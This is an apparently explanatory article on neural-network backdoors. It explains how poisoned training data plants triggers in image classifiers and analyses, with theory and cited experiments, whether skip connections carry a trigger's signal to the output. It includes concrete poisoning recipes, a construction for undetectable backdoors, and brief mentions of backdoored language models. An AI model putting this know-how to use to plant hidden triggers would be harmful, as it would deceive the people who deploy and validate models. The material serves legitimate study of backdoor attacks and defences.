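# How model architecture affects whether a backdoor trigger reaches the output

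## Backdoors, skip connections and what it means for a trigger to survive

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a neural network. When the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the network gives the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise it works normally. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. The trigger for these may be a small patch in a corner or a faint overlay on the whole picture. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, lists backdoor poisoning of predictive systems as a violation of integrity, not of availability. The system stays up and is mostly right, but an attacker can dictate some of its answers.

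A neural network processes an image through many layers, and a backdoor trigger can be just a few pixels. For the trigger to affect the output, the network has to detect those pixels and preserve their effect through the last layer. How much this depends on the network's architecture is an open question.

### Planting a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) describe a customer who lacks the computing power to train a network and sends the job to an outside trainer. The customer specifies the architecture, gets back trained weights, and accepts them if the network is accurate enough on held-out images that the trainer never had. Because the customer has fixed the number and size of the layers, a dishonest trainer can't add a second network to detect the trigger and a final layer to override the normal answer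 when the trigger is detected. The trainer must instead find weights that fit the detector into the existing architecture, which ordinary training can do if the data is poisoned.

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset with 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, divided equally into ten classes. An attacker could pick 2,500 of these images at random, stamp a 3×3 black-and-white patch in the corner of each as the trigger, and label them all "automobile". The poisoning rate, which is the share of training examples that carry both the trigger and the attacker's label, would be 5%. The patch covers 9 of an image's 1,024 pixels, or less than 1%. About 250 of the chosen images would already show automobiles, so about 2,250 labels would be false. *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022) used very nearly this method.

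Training then runs as usual. The network can reduce its error on the 47,500 untouched images only by learning what cats, trucks and the other classes look like. The stamped images are all labeled "automobile", whether they show a frog or a ship, so their content barely helps predict the label, while the patch predicts it perfectly. Weights that detect the patch and raise the score for "automobile" therefore reduce the error, and training tends to produce them.

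Papers calculate the poisoning rate slightly differently. Gu and colleagues add stamped copies to the training set, whereas *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) replaces the originals. Adding 2,500 copies to 50,000 images gives a rate of 4.8%, compared with 5% if they replace originals. This difference hardly matters here but is larger at high rates. Attacks also differ in how they assign labels. The example above is "all-to-one" because every triggered image is assigned to a single target class. An "all-to-all" attack labels each triggered image as the class after its original one.

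### Why one number is not enough

Researchers score a backdoored model on two measures. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. Benign accuracy (BA) is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger.

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. If the network classifies 9,200 of them correctly, its BA is 92%. The tester then stamps the patch on the 9,000 test images that do not show automobiles. If the network classifies 8,730 of these as automobiles, its ASR is 97%. The tester leaves out the 1,000 images of automobiles because they would count as successes with or without a backdoor, giving even a clean network an ASR of around 10%.

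ASR and BA need to be read together. A network that labels every image "automobile", the attacker's target class, has an ASR of 100% but a BA of 10%, so nobody would deploy it. A defender who damages the weights until the network labels every image "frog" reduces ASR to zero, but BA is again 10%. A claim that an architectural change stops the trigger therefore means little unless we also know how the change affects accuracy on ordinary images. The attacker also needs high BA so that the backdoored network passes the customer's validation, which uses images without the trigger.

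If ASR falls, the model no longer classifies the stamped frog as an automobile, but the pair doesn't show whether the new label is frog or another wrong class, such as ship. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) also tracks how many triggered images the model assigns to their original class, which is a stricter test of whether a repair has worked.

### Patch, overlay and warp

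Three triggers recur in the literature. The stamped patch is usually called BadNets, after the paper by Gu and colleagues.

The Blended trigger comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. It mixes a key image k into the original image x at a ratio α between 0 and 1:

α·k + (1 − α)·x

With α at 0.2, a pixel of brightness 100 under a key pixel of brightness 250 becomes 0.2 × 250 + 0.8 × 100 = 130. Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon and a field of random noise as keys, each spread over the entire picture. The attacker can keep α small in the training data, where someone might notice the key, and raise it when using the backdoor. Karayalçin and colleagues describe a Blended trigger that covers the whole image, while Yang and colleagues list a 3×3 patch as the pattern for their Blended attack, so results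 labeled "Blended" can involve quite different triggers.

WaNet shifts the existing content of a picture instead of adding to it. Nguyen and Tran draw random offsets on a coarse 4×4 grid, shrink them, and interpolate smoothly between them to get a small displacement for every pixel. They then resample every poisoned image through this one fixed field. Its effect on pixel values depends on the picture. A machine can detect the change along edges, but there is almost none in a patch of plain sky. Training also includes a "noise mode", in which images warped by a randomly disturbed version of the field keep their true labels. Nguyen and Tran added it because networks trained without it tended to learn pixel-level artefacts of warping instead of the particular warp.

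The patch, the Hello Kitty overlay and the warp differ greatly in ways that matter for studying routes through a network. A detector can find the patch by examining one small region. The overlay produces a different local cue at every position, and the warp has no fixed pixel pattern.

### Four ways to wire an image classifier

In a plain network the layers form a single stack, and each layer's output replaces its input: z_i = f(z_{i-1}), where z_i is the output of layer i. The standard example is VGG, introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014). Its convolution layers slide 3×3 filters over the image, so each output value depends on a 3×3 neighbourhood in the layer below. Two such layers cover 5×5 and three cover 7×7, so the network combines information from distant parts of the image only gradually. VGG's deeper versions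 have 16 to 19 layers with weights, and five pooling steps that keep only the largest value in each 2×2 window. If the filters of some layer do not respond to the patch, no other path carries it to later layers.

Residual networks, or ResNets, add a bypass. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, built them from blocks of the form

z_i = f(z_{i-1}) + z_{i-1}

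where f, the residual branch, is a short stack of two or three convolution layers, and the second term is the skip connection, which hands the block's input straight to its output. ResNet-18, a small version common in backdoor research, has eight such blocks. If the residual branch outputs zero, the block's output equals its input and whatever mark the patch has made goes on unchanged. A plain layer that output zero would have wiped it out.

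Kaiming He and colleagues write that with skip connections "all information is always passed through". This is true of the connection itself, but the network can still lose some of that information. After each addition, a step sets negative values to zero. Where the size of the representation changes, a learned projection can replace the plain copy. The residual branch can also produce the negative of what the skip connection carries, so that the two cancel.

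DenseNet, introduced in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016), avoids the cancellation by concatenating layer outputs instead of adding them. Each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers, so z_i = f([z_0, z_1, …, z_{i-1}]). A stack of L layers then has L(L+1)/2 direct connections where a plain one has L, so five layers have 15 instead of 5. Every later layer receives an early layer's response to the patch in its original form. This holds only within a "dense block". Transition layers between blocks convolve and pool everything, and in some versions halve the number of channels, so no unaltered copy runs through the whole network.

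The vision transformer (ViT), introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), has no convolution layers. It cuts a 224 by 224 pixel picture into 196 tiles of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each tile into a vector called a token. It also adds a "class token", which starts with no picture content and whose final state determines the answer. In each block, self-attention lets every token take in information from every other token, and then a small network processes each token on its own.

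In a vision transformer, the attention and MLP steps in each block both have a skip connection around them. The base model has 12 blocks and so 24 skip connections, three times as many as ResNet-18, which means it can't serve as an example of a network without them. But these skip connections carry information only from each token to the same token. Information about a trigger patch in the bottom right tile could pass along them to the last layer without affecting the output, because the classifier uses only the class token. For the trigger to affect the output, attention has to move that information to the class token at some point.

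Comparisons between named architectures make it hard to isolate the effect of skip connections. VGG and ResNet, for example, also differ in pooling, parameter count, and the large fully connected layers at the end of VGG. A more controlled comparison would use a ResNet and a plain network with the same depth, width and number of parameters but no skip connections. Kaiming He and colleagues built such pairs to study accuracy.

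### The hypothesis, and what "survive" means in it

The hypothesis is that skip connections carry a trigger's signal forward, and that the signal dies out in networks that lack them or have dispersed representations. Its most direct statement comes from a study of federated learning, where many participants train copies of one model and a server combines their updates. In *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) expect attacks to weaken in architectures "lacking cross-layer shortcuts or exhibiting highly dispersed representations". The residual equation makes it plausible that skip connections carry the signal forward, but a trigger can "survive" in at least three senses, which papers often conflate.

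One question is how easily the network learns the trigger during training, measured by how few poisoned examples the optimiser needs to find weights that link the patch to the target class. The word "shortcut" can cause confusion here because it is both an older name for a skip connection and a common name for an easily learned cue. Yang and colleagues use it in both senses, and when they suggest that skip connections help a network learn such cues, they are making a claim about training.

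Forward survival concerns a trained network and a single input. To test for it, we hold the weights fixed, run the image with and without the patch, and follow the difference between the two runs from layer to layer to see whether it reaches the output and whether it changes the network's answer. It may reach the output without changing the answer. In any network with a high ASR, it does change the answer for most triggered inputs, whatever the architecture. The remaining questions are whether the signal went through the skip connections or the residual branches, and whether it would still arrive with one of them blocked.

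A backdoor is persistent if it still works after somebody changes the model's weights by fine-tuning on clean data, pruning neurons, or averaging the model with other participants' models. Gu and colleagues asked early on whether a backdoor in a classifier of US traffic signs would survive if a new owner kept the convolution layers and retrained the final layers from scratch on clean images of Swedish signs.

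The answers can differ. A network might learn a trigger from very few examples but lose it after a little fine-tuning. A defender might block the signal while the model runs but leave in place weights that would respond to the trigger again once the block is removed. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), a paper on backdoor defence in language models, draws this distinction in its title. In federated learning, a single ASR figure combines all these effects. A lower ASR for one architecture might mean that the participants' models never learned the trigger well, or that averaging the models weakened it, and neither would show that the signal fails to cross the layers.

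### Dispersed in what sense?

The other half of the hypothesis is harder to pin down, because "dispersed" can describe the architecture, the backdoor or the trigger.

In an architecture, mixing is the spread of local information across positions. Attention can mix the whole image in the first block, while a stack of 3×3 filters needs many layers to do so. It isn't obvious whether mixing helps a trigger survive. It could dilute the signal from a small patch among 196 tokens, or it could carry that signal to the class token sooner.

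A backdoor is dispersed if it depends on many neurons or channels and concentrated if it depends on few. Gu and colleagues were describing the concentrated kind when they wrote of dedicated neurons that respond only to the trigger. The difference most obviously affects persistence, since a defender can prune three neurons more easily than three hundred. But ease of removal also depends on how many directions in activation space the backdoor uses. A signal that raises four neurons by equal amounts uses only one direction, and a defender who knows that direction can remove the signal in one step. Karayalçin and colleagues point out that features in a transformer need not line up with individual neurons, so a backdoor there could look widely spread when counted in neurons and extremely compact when counted in directions.

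Finally, a trigger's energy may be spread over many spatial frequencies, from slow changes in shading to sharp edges. This is a property of the image, not of any network. It is also a poor guide to how local a trigger is. For example, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel on a dark background as a trigger for handwritten digits, and such a pixel has equal energy at every frequency. Wang and colleagues also use the word in this sense, for triggers with a fractal pattern. They expect this kind of spread to help the trigger survive, whereas dispersed representations in the network are supposed to hinder it.

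## What theory says about a small perturbation passing through many layers

Whether a backdoor trigger reaches a trained network's output depends on how the patch's effect changes from layer to layer. This effect is the difference between the network's runs on the same image with and without the patch, written d_0 at the input and d_i after layer i.

For small differences, calculus gives a good approximation of what each layer does. A layer's Jacobian, written J, is the matrix of its partial derivatives: the entry in row j and column k is the rate at which output j changes as input k changes. A plain layer turns d_{i-1} into roughly J_i d_{i-1}, so L of them in a row give

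d_L ≈ J_L ⋯ J_2 J_1 d_0

A residual block adds its input back, which adds the identity matrix I to the Jacobian. If J_i now stands for the Jacobian of the residual branch alone, and we leave out the step that sets negative values to zero after each addition, then

d_L ≈ (I + J_L) ⋯ (I + J_2)(I + J_1) d_0

A real trigger may be too large for this linear approximation. Turning nine pixels black and white changes those pixels a lot, and a trained detector might respond only when all nine are right. The derivatives at the clean image would then not capture that response. The formulas become exact, even for a real patch, if we average each Jacobian along the straight line between the layer's inputs in the clean and triggered runs. But we can't learn these averages by making small changes to a clean image.

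### Ten layers with a gain of 0.5

Suppose the patch produces a difference of length 1 in some direction, and every layer halves a difference in that direction without rotating it. After ten plain layers, the difference has length 0.5^10, or about 0.001.

If a skip connection is added around every layer and the weights stay the same, the signal's final length depends on the direction of each branch's output. If the output points the same way as the incoming signal, each block multiplies the signal by 1.5, giving a final length of 1.5^10, or about 58. If it is at right angles to the incoming signal, Pythagoras' theorem gives a factor of √(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 1.118 per block and a final length of about 3. If it points the opposite way, each block halves the signal, and the final length is about 0.001, as in the plain network.

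| Network | Factor per layer | Length after ten layers | Length with one skip connection removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5 | 0.001 | not applicable |
| Residual, branches aligned | 1.5 | 58 | 19 |
| Residual, branches at right angles | 1.118 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Residual, branches opposed | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The aligned and opposed cases differ by a factor of 59,049, even though every branch has a gain of 0.5 and every block has a skip connection.

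Removing one skip connection leaves that block with only its branch, so in the aligned network its factor drops from 1.5 to 0.5 and the final signal falls threefold, from 58 to 19. This calculation is compatible with the collapse in ASR that Yang, Li and colleagues saw after weakening a single skip connection in a backdoored network, but it doesn't predict one, because ASR counts how often the signal is strong enough to change the answer. The drop would make the attack fail if "automobile" needs a signal of 30 to win, but not if it needs 10.

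### Counting the routes

Multiplying out the brackets for two blocks gives

(I + J_2)(I + J_1) = I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2 J_1

Each term corresponds to a route through the network. The signal can bypass both branches, pass through either one, or pass through both. A network with L blocks has 2^L routes, so ten blocks give 1,024.

In the aligned example, a route through k branches delivers 0.5^k. The route that uses only skip connections delivers 1 of the total of 58. The route through all ten branches is the earlier plain network, and delivers 0.001. Routes through two, three or four branches together deliver about 39. Most of the signal therefore passes through both skip connections and branches, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two carried it.

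This view of residual networks comes from *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016). They trained a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, then deleted the residual branch of one block at a time, leaving its skip connection in place. Accuracy barely changed, except for a modest drop at the few blocks that shrink the representation. Deleting any one layer of a 15-layer VGG network reduced accuracy to chance. Deleting ten branches left the residual network with 2^44 routes and an error rate of around 20%.

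The fact that residual networks tolerate the loss of a branch does not show that they also tolerate the loss of a skip connection. Deleting a branch removes every route that passes through it and keeps the shorter routes that bypass it. Deleting a skip connection removes the routes that bypass the branch, so all the remaining routes pass through it. Each deletion halves the number of routes, but in the aligned example, losing a branch reduces the signal by a factor of 1.5, while losing a skip connection reduces it by a factor of 3.

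Veit and colleagues also measured how much gradient, the signal that training sends backwards to adjust the weights, arrives by routes of different lengths. The amount fell roughly exponentially with the number of branches on the route. The average route passes through 27 branches, but almost all of the gradient came from routes with between 5 and 17, which make up 0.45% of all routes. When they trained a new network with only about 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, its error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for normal training. A gradient going backwards along a route passes through the same Jacobians as a small difference going forwards, so long routes probably transmit typical differences weakly too. A trigger may not behave like a typical difference, because training can favour its direction in particular.

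The count of 2^L creates a puzzle of its own, because a sum of so many terms ought to explode in a deep network. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derive the expansion for nonlinear branches and confirm that it does. They multiply each branch's output by a number λ and expand in powers of λ:

R(z) = z + λ Σ F_i(z) + λ² Σ F'_j(z) F_i(z) + …

Here F_i is a branch, F'_j is the Jacobian of a later branch, and the last sum runs over all pairs with i before j. With λ at 1 and no normalisation layers, which keep activations at a standard scale, their network reached 85.2% on CIFAR-10 with 10 blocks but would not train with 100 or 1,000. With batch normalisation, the usual kind in image classifiers, the 100- and 1,000-block networks reached 89.0% and 88.3%. Setting λ to 1/√n, where n is the number of blocks, worked nearly as well without normalisation, giving 89.0% and 86.8%.

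In the ten-layer example, scaling the branches by λ = 1/√10 reduces each branch's gain from 0.5 to 0.158 and the aligned total from 58 to 4.3. With λ = 1/10, the total is only 1.6. The figure of 58 is therefore a poor guide to networks designed to limit this growth.

### Random networks and trained ones

Mean-field theory predicts how the representations of two inputs change as they pass through a network with random weights and very wide layers. *Mean Field Residual Networks* (Yang and Schoenholz, 2017) applies the theory to networks with skip connections and tracks the cosine of the angle between the two representations. The cosine is 1 if the representations point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

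Earlier work had shown that in a plain network with the tanh activation function, this cosine approaches a fixed value exponentially fast. The value depends on how widely the random weights vary. In the stable regime it is 1, so a clean image and its stamped copy become indistinguishable in direction after a few layers. In the chaotic regime the cosine moves towards 0, so the network magnifies the effect of a small patch until two nearly identical images have unrelated representations. In residual tanh networks the cosine approaches its fixed value only at a polynomial rate, which preserves much of the geometry of the inputs through many layers.

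Most image classifiers use ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero, or something close to it. Yang and Schoenholz found that activations grow exponentially with depth in residual networks with ReLU. With one of their settings, the squared length of the activations multiplies by about 2.27 per layer, and their simulations overflowed after around 100 layers. The distance between the representations of the clean and stamped images also grows exponentially, but the cosine between them approaches 1, with a gap that shrinks as one over the square of the depth. The difference therefore grows in absolute terms but shrinks relative to the activations, so whether the trigger "survives" depends on which of these we measure. The theory covers fully connected layers without batch normalisation, so it doesn't describe a standard ResNet directly.

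Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, computed the Jacobian of each residual branch in trained classifiers and the directions in which its gain is greatest. Those directions were unrelated from block to block before training, but after training they agreed across blocks. The output directions also agreed with the input directions, which is the aligned case in the table. This held only for a limited number of directions, and that number increased with the number of classes.

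The gains were not constant, however. In a fully connected network of 16 blocks trained on CIFAR-10, the top gain at block i was close to 1/i from about the fifth block on. If ten blocks followed this rule from the start, the total would be

(1 + 1)(1 + 1/2)(1 + 1/3) ⋯ (1 + 1/10) = 11

which grows in proportion to depth instead of exponentially. Li and Papyan then trained a network of eight blocks without skip connections, because the version with 16 would not converge, and the alignment disappeared.

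The 1/i rule holds at training images, but they also observed, in a side remark, exponential growth at the boundary between two classes, where the network is undecided. This may matter more for backdoors. A successful trigger moves an image from one class to another, so such a boundary lies somewhere between the clean and stamped versions. Exponential growth there would favour strong amplification of the trigger, but they studied only clean networks, and nobody has measured growth along a trigger's direction in those networks.

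*Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) measured the gains of whole residual blocks, including the skip connection, on CIFAR-10 images. A large share of the directions had a gain of exactly 1, so the block passed them on unchanged. A fair number had a gain above 1, and some had a gain of 0. Over an entire stage of many blocks, there was no longer a large group of directions with a gain of 1, and a few directions had very large gains. A single trained residual network can therefore preserve, amplify or erase a small difference, depending on its direction.

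### Why the patch's signal can't be judged alone

Skip connections carry the signal from the frog as well as the signal from the patch. The output depends on how large the patch's contribution to the last layer is relative to the contribution of everything in the picture that suggests "frog". Multiplying both by 58, or both by 0.001, would not change that ratio, and normalisation layers largely remove such common factors anyway.

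Relative gains can even reverse the expected result. Suppose each layer of a plain network multiplies the patch's signal by 0.5 and the frog's by 0.4. After ten layers both signals are tiny, but the ratio of patch to frog has grown by a factor of (0.5/0.4)^10 ≈ 9.3. With aligned skip connections, the multipliers become 1.5 and 1.4, and the ratio grows by only (1.5/1.4)^10 ≈ 2.0. If the patch's and frog's multipliers are swapped, the ratio falls to 0.11 of its initial value in the plain network and 0.50 in the residual one.

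In this calculation, skip connections keep the two signals closer to their proportions at the input. This limits how much the branches can strengthen or weaken the trigger relative to the other signal. Training on poisoned data rewards a network for strengthening the trigger, so it isn't clear that skip connections help the attacker once training is over.

A gain of 0.5 per layer is also an odd assumption for a trained plain network. A network that halved every signal ten times without rescaling would have trouble recognising even ordinary images. Training on those images raises the gain in directions that help classify them, and the poisoned examples do the same for the trigger's direction. A plain network needs a gain of 1 per layer to deliver the patch at full strength and 1.5 to match the aligned residual network, and its architecture allows both.

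Skip connections could matter more while the network is still learning. The gradient that would raise a plain network's gain passes through the same product of Jacobians, so if each of ten layers halves it, it reaches the bottom of the network at about a thousandth of its original size. This is a reason to expect a deep plain network to learn a trigger slowly, like everything else it learns, but it doesn't imply that the trigger's signal will fade once the network has learned it.

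### A floor as well as a ceiling

A function is Lipschitz if there is a number b such that its outputs are never more than b times as far apart as its inputs. It is bi-Lipschitz if there is also a lower limit, a, greater than zero:

a‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ b‖x − y‖

A Lipschitz upper bound limits how much a function can amplify a difference between two inputs, and a positive lower bound prevents the function from erasing that difference. When functions are applied in sequence, their upper bounds multiply, and so do their lower bounds. Upper bounds are more familiar in backdoor research, where the defence channel Lipschitz pruning uses them to identify suspicious channels.

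A skip connection can supply the floor. If the residual branch has a ceiling K below 1, it can cancel at most a fraction K of any difference the skip connection carries. The block is then bi-Lipschitz, with a floor of 1 − K and a ceiling of 1 + K. Over ten blocks with K = 0.5, the limits are 0.5^10 and 1.5^10, as shown in the opposed and aligned rows of the table. A plain layer with a ceiling of 0.5 can reduce some differences to zero unless its weights happen to provide a floor.

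This is the clearest theoretical advantage that skip connections give a trigger, but trained networks don't always meet the condition. *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* reports gains of 0 in some directions for blocks with skip connections, so those blocks have no positive lower bound on gain.

### Undetectable backdoors and depth

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) use bi-Lipschitz conditions to prove that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that nobody can reliably detect, even with unlimited computing power and a full copy of the weights. The trainer holds a secret pattern z, which raises or lowers every pixel by one step. Adding z to any image leaves the network's output almost unchanged, whereas a stamped patch is meant to change the output. An attacker could use z to make two different inputs match in a system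 that compares them.

The trick is in the first layer, a matrix A that turns n input values into a much smaller number m and stays fixed during training. An honest trainer fills A with random numbers from a normal distribution. A dishonest trainer first chooses z, then draws each row of A at random on the condition that its product with z is tiny, at most about √n/2^(n/m), and trains the rest of the network as usual. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, and Az is almost zero, the later layers receive nearly the same values for x and x + z.

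The theorem shows that no test can tell the honest and dishonest networks apart with an advantage of more than about √(m/n), which is small when the first layer compresses heavily. It also shows that, if certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, nobody without z can efficiently find a pair of inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close. The trainer's advantage grows as 2^(n/m), divided by factors that depend on the sizes and the later layers.

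The second part needs the layers after A to be bi-Lipschitz. The upper bound keeps the tiny difference Az from growing into a visible one. The lower bound keeps these layers from mapping distant points close together, so anyone who finds two inputs with close outputs for the whole network has also found such a pair for A, which would contradict the assumption about lattices.

For forward survival, this means that the first layer largely decides what happens to a difference. The pattern z practically vanishes there and can't recover. An ordinary patch that gets through A must still make some difference at the output, however many layers follow. Bogdanov and colleagues work this out for feedforward networks without skip connections, so the result is a counterexample to any claim that a signal has to die out in a deep plain network. (The general form of the theorem allows any bi-Lipschitz function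 after A, so residual blocks with weak enough branches would qualify too.)

The guarantee may be very weak in practice. The networks in the theorem use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small number, commonly 0.01, instead of setting them to zero. Ten such steps contribute a factor of 0.01^10, or 10^-20, to the lower bound, and a difference that small is nonzero but negligible in practice.

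Ordinary classifiers also fall outside the theorem, because a layer with fewer outputs than inputs always reduces some differences between inputs to zero. An image classifier must reduce thousands of values to perhaps ten scores. Bogdanov and colleagues avoided this in their demonstration by training a network to produce embeddings (vectors that represent images) for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Only the network's fixed first layer reduces the number of values, from 784 to 256. A linear classifier applied to the embeddings was about 89% accurate.

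At that size 2^(n/m) is only about 8, so the theorem gives almost no exponential advantage. They could still bring an image and its backdoored version orders of magnitude closer together than two images of the same class, but they have not calculated how detectable the backdoor is at specific settings like these.

### How poisoned data changes the gain

All of these propagation results take the trained weights as given. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) instead derive exactly how strongly a very small model responds to a trigger after training on poisoned data.

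The data has two equally large classes, each a cloud of points around its own centre. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, moves those points a distance α in the trigger's direction, and gives them the other class's label. The poisoning rate over the whole training set is therefore π/2. The distance α measures the trigger's strength, which corresponds to how visible the patch is.

The model is a single "quadratic neuron":

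f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The sign of f(x) gives the class. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second squares how far x extends in a direction u, the neuron's feature. Seddik and Seddik compare two regimes. Without feature learning, β is zero, which leaves only the linear term. With feature learning, u points along the direction that best picks out the trigger, given the noise in the data, and training determines β.

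In the linear regime, the poisoned points tilt w in proportion to πα. The trigger shifts a test image by α in the same direction, so the image's score changes in proportion to πα². To keep the attack success rate constant as π shrinks, the attacker must hold πα² constant, so the trigger strength α must grow as π^(-1/2).

With feature learning, the poisoned points also give β a negative value proportional to πα². On a triggered image the squared feature is about α², so this term moves the score in proportion to πα⁴. The required strength is then proportional to π^(-1/4). If the attacker poisons 1/100 as many examples, the trigger must be 10 times stronger in the linear regime but only about 3.2 times stronger with feature learning.

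On clean data β is zero, so the poison creates the detector. It barely lowers benign accuracy, which changes only in proportion to π² in both regimes. When poison is rare, feature learning doesn't raise the highest ASR that a strong trigger can reach. For classes that a clean model separates with 93% accuracy, that limit is about 98.5% in both regimes.

Fixing u in the ideal direction favors the attacker, so Seddik and Seddik also let training choose u. With a tenth of one class poisoned, the learned direction had 95% of the maximum overlap with the trigger at a shift of 4 noise units and 64% at a shift of 16. Partial overlap is enough for the less demanding scaling if it exceeds roughly π^(1/4) of the maximum, which is 32% when π is 1% and 10% when π is 0.01%. A random direction among the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image would typically have an overlap of about 2%, so a model with frozen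 random features is limited to the more demanding linear scaling.

They offer this as a mechanism for Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs to backdoor a language model stays nearly constant as the training set grows. It explains the finding only in part, because if the data grows tenfold and the number of poisoned examples stays the same, π falls tenfold and the trigger still has to be 1.8 times stronger.

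Seddik and Seddik analyze a single neuron, which has no depth or skip connections, and leave even one hidden layer to future work. The scaling laws describe how easily a model learns a trigger. They would be relevant to skip connections only if skip connections changed how readily a network adapts its features to a rare cue, which the theory doesn't address.

The experiments use one pair of classes from each of three image datasets: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. For each pair, Seddik and Seddik estimated the class centres and the noise, then drew 10,000 artificial training points with the same statistics. The trigger was the direction in which the data varies most. They varied π from 1% to 36% and searched for the trigger strength that gave an ASR of 60% or 90%. For all three pairs, the fitted exponents were close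 to the predicted values of −1/4 with feature learning and −1/2 without it. By this description, the models were never given real images, so the agreement mainly confirms the algebra.

With π at 1%, the reported ASRs were as follows.

| Dataset | Trigger strength α | ASR with feature learning | ASR without |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 97% | 15% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 95% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 53% | 33% |
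| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 97% | 28% |

The CIFAR-10 figures without feature learning are close to what we'd expect with no backdoor, because that model already misclassified about a third of clean images. Benign accuracy was higher with feature learning than without it, at 97% versus 85% on MNIST and about 71% versus 66% on CIFAR-10, but the theory predicts no such gap. The two models must therefore differ on the image data in something besides the trigger detector, and this may account for part of the difference in ASR.

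Seddik and Seddik also trained the same neural network architecture in two ways, once with frozen features and once with features free to adapt. A weaker trigger was enough when the features could adapt, at every value of π they tried, on artificial data and on all three image datasets.

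## Experiments that weaken skip connections in networks already backdoored

A trigger's signal could pass through a trained network's skip connections, its residual branches or both. To find out which, researchers can weaken the skip connections in a backdoored network and test whether the trigger still works. Yang and colleagues did this with ResNet-18, drawing on research into adversarial examples, which don't involve a backdoor.

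### The clue from adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image an attacker has altered slightly to make a clean network misclassify it. The attacker computes how the network's error changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the error, and repeats. An attacker who can't see inside the target network can use a different network, the source, for these calculations and hope the altered image fools the target too. Researchers call this transfer.

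During backpropagation, each residual block multiplies the gradient by I + J, where J is the Jacobian of the residual branch. *Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) multiplies J by a number γ below 1, so that a larger share of the gradient comes through the skip connections. In the backdoor experiments, the decay factor γ instead reduces the skip connection's contribution.

The first test used a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, to alter images by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. When the gradient bypassed the last two residual branches, the share of altered images that VGG19 misclassified rose from 52.52% to 62.10%. The next test used eight source networks to attack Inception V3. Halving J raised the success rate from 36.01% to 65.48% with DenseNet-201 as the source, but only from 23.23% to 28.92% with ResNet-18, the smallest gain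 of the eight.

This is only indirect evidence about triggers. Wu and colleagues changed how the attacker designs a perturbation, but every network still classified the images with all its connections intact. The perturbations fooled VGG19 on 62% of the images even though it has no skip connections, so a perturbation designed using skip connections doesn't need them to reach the output. An adversarial example also exploits weaknesses a clean network already has, whereas a backdoor depends on one that the attacker planted.

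*On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by most of the same researchers, reports a similar gain with Inception V3 as the source model. Inception V3 has no skip connections, but its blocks contain parallel routes with different numbers of layers. Shrinking the gradient once per convolution layer, so that short routes counted for more, raised attack success against VGG19 from 28.14% to 41.40%. The benefit therefore seems to come from short routes in general. Wang, Mo and colleagues also found that the perturbations spread from local details to the whole image as the branches' share of the gradient was reduced. A 3×3 patch is among the most local triggers, so it may not benefit in the same way.

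The transfer effect itself looks solid. *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes a different transfer method that worked even better when combined with the skip-connection method. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, warn that researchers had tested many transfer methods only with a basic optimiser, so the gains might vanish with a better one. But Wu and colleagues had already added their skip-connection method to a combination of two stronger attacks, and it raised success against VGG19 from 87.16% to 93.00%.

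### Weak skip connections during training

Yang and colleagues first weakened every skip connection while the network was learning. Each block of a ResNet-18 computed

z_i = f(z_{i-1}) + γ·z_{i-1}

with γ between 0 and 1. They describe this as reducing the gradient from the skip connections, but in the equation γ also scales the forward signal.

Small values of γ had almost no effect on ASR or BA, though the paper gives no figures for this experiment. If the networks kept the same γ during testing, the patch's signal must have reached the output mostly through the residual branches, which contradicts the simplest version of the hypothesis.

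Yang and colleagues note that this fits the success of backdoor attacks on VGG, which has no skip connections. In a comparison in *SoK* (2023), a systematic evaluation of backdoor triggers, VGG had a higher ASR than ResNet at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and a similar one at higher rates. Skip connections are therefore not necessary for a backdoor, but a network that has them might still come to depend on them.

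### Weakening one skip connection at a time

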